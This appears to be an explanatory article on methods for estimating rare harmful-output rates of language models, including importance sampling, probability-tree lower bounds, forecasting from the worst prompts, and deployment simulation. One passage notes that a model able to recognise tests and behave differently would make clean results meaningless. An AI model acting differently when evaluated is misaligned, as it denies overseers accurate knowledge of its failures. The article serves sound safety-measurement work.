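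In tests on the 313 requests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm rates much lower than that. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and those depend entirely on the assumption.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a similar method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. They retrained the model to make the event more common, and monitored the weights that correct for this so that a few samples didn't dominate the estimate. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with the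 computation for training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is good evidence that the approach can work, but they tried it only on small models, and many of the events were as simple as the appearance of certain tokens.

Liu and colleagues pause an unaltered model partway through writing many answers, copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's probability, so the estimate stays correct on average however they choose which answers to copy or drop. To get a useful estimate from a limited number of samples, they still need the model's internal signals to identify which unfinished answers are dangerous.

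### Bounds that need no luck

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a minimum for the failure rate instead of estimating it. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives the probability of each branch. Their program searches the branches that look most dangerous and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true failure rate for that prompt can't be lower than this sum, however many harmful answers the search misses.

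In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Direct sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on their rate. Searching for harmful answers with the same computing budget proved that the rate was at least 1 in 2.4 million, so the model could fail even though the direct sample was clean.

This method can refute a claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, but it can't certify that the model is safe. The upper bound still comes from counting. To lower it by searching, the program would have to find harmless answers that together account for nearly all the probability, and long answers have too many branches for that. The result also depends on the definition of harm. In these experiments the program identified harmful answers by looking for a few keywords, and in a test about hacking it counted any answer that named Scapy,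 an ordinary tool for analysing network traffic, as harmful.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures across many prompts from a much smaller test. For each test prompt they measure the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it. They then look at how the worst probability rises as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

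−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

and estimate C and k from the ten most failure-prone prompts.

If the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, then −ln Q, where Q is the failure probability, falls by a third when the number of prompts increases tenfold. Extending this trend gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. Developers can therefore use a test with no failures to predict that some prompts will fail often.

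Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all test sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

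Instead of running the missing trials, the method assumes that the curve continues beyond the test data and that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would break the second assumption.

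The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also relies on failures being concentrated in certain prompts. It learns where failures occur, samples those prompts more heavily, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Among models that all answered more than 99.9% of questions correctly, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. If the method misses a group of failures, its estimate will probably be too low.

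### Whether the test resembles use

Every method that averages over prompts needs a distribution of prompts, and the estimated failure rate can change with that distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by a fixed random procedure and search in stages for longer or more repetitive answers. If one prompt in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those reaches the third, the estimated rate for the third stage is 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 queries can be enough, and the method works on commercial models whose internals are hidden. But Eshra and colleagues warn that their rates are for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

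Ordinary safety tests have the same problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages, and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This doesn't show that the tests are unlike real attacks, because most of the users were not attackers. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently, clean test results put no upper bound on its failure rate in use.

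Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make testing resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. They compared the predicted and actual rates of various kinds of misbehaviour for three GPT-5 model releases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method predicted trends correctly 92% of the time.

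The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were better than those from deliberately difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories of forbidden content. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. It assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is less likely if the new model can do more.

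Realistic prompts don't reduce the number of trials needed to bound the rate of rare failures. If a developer replayed 100,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 100,000. At ChatGPT's reported volume, that rate would produce 75,000 failures a day.
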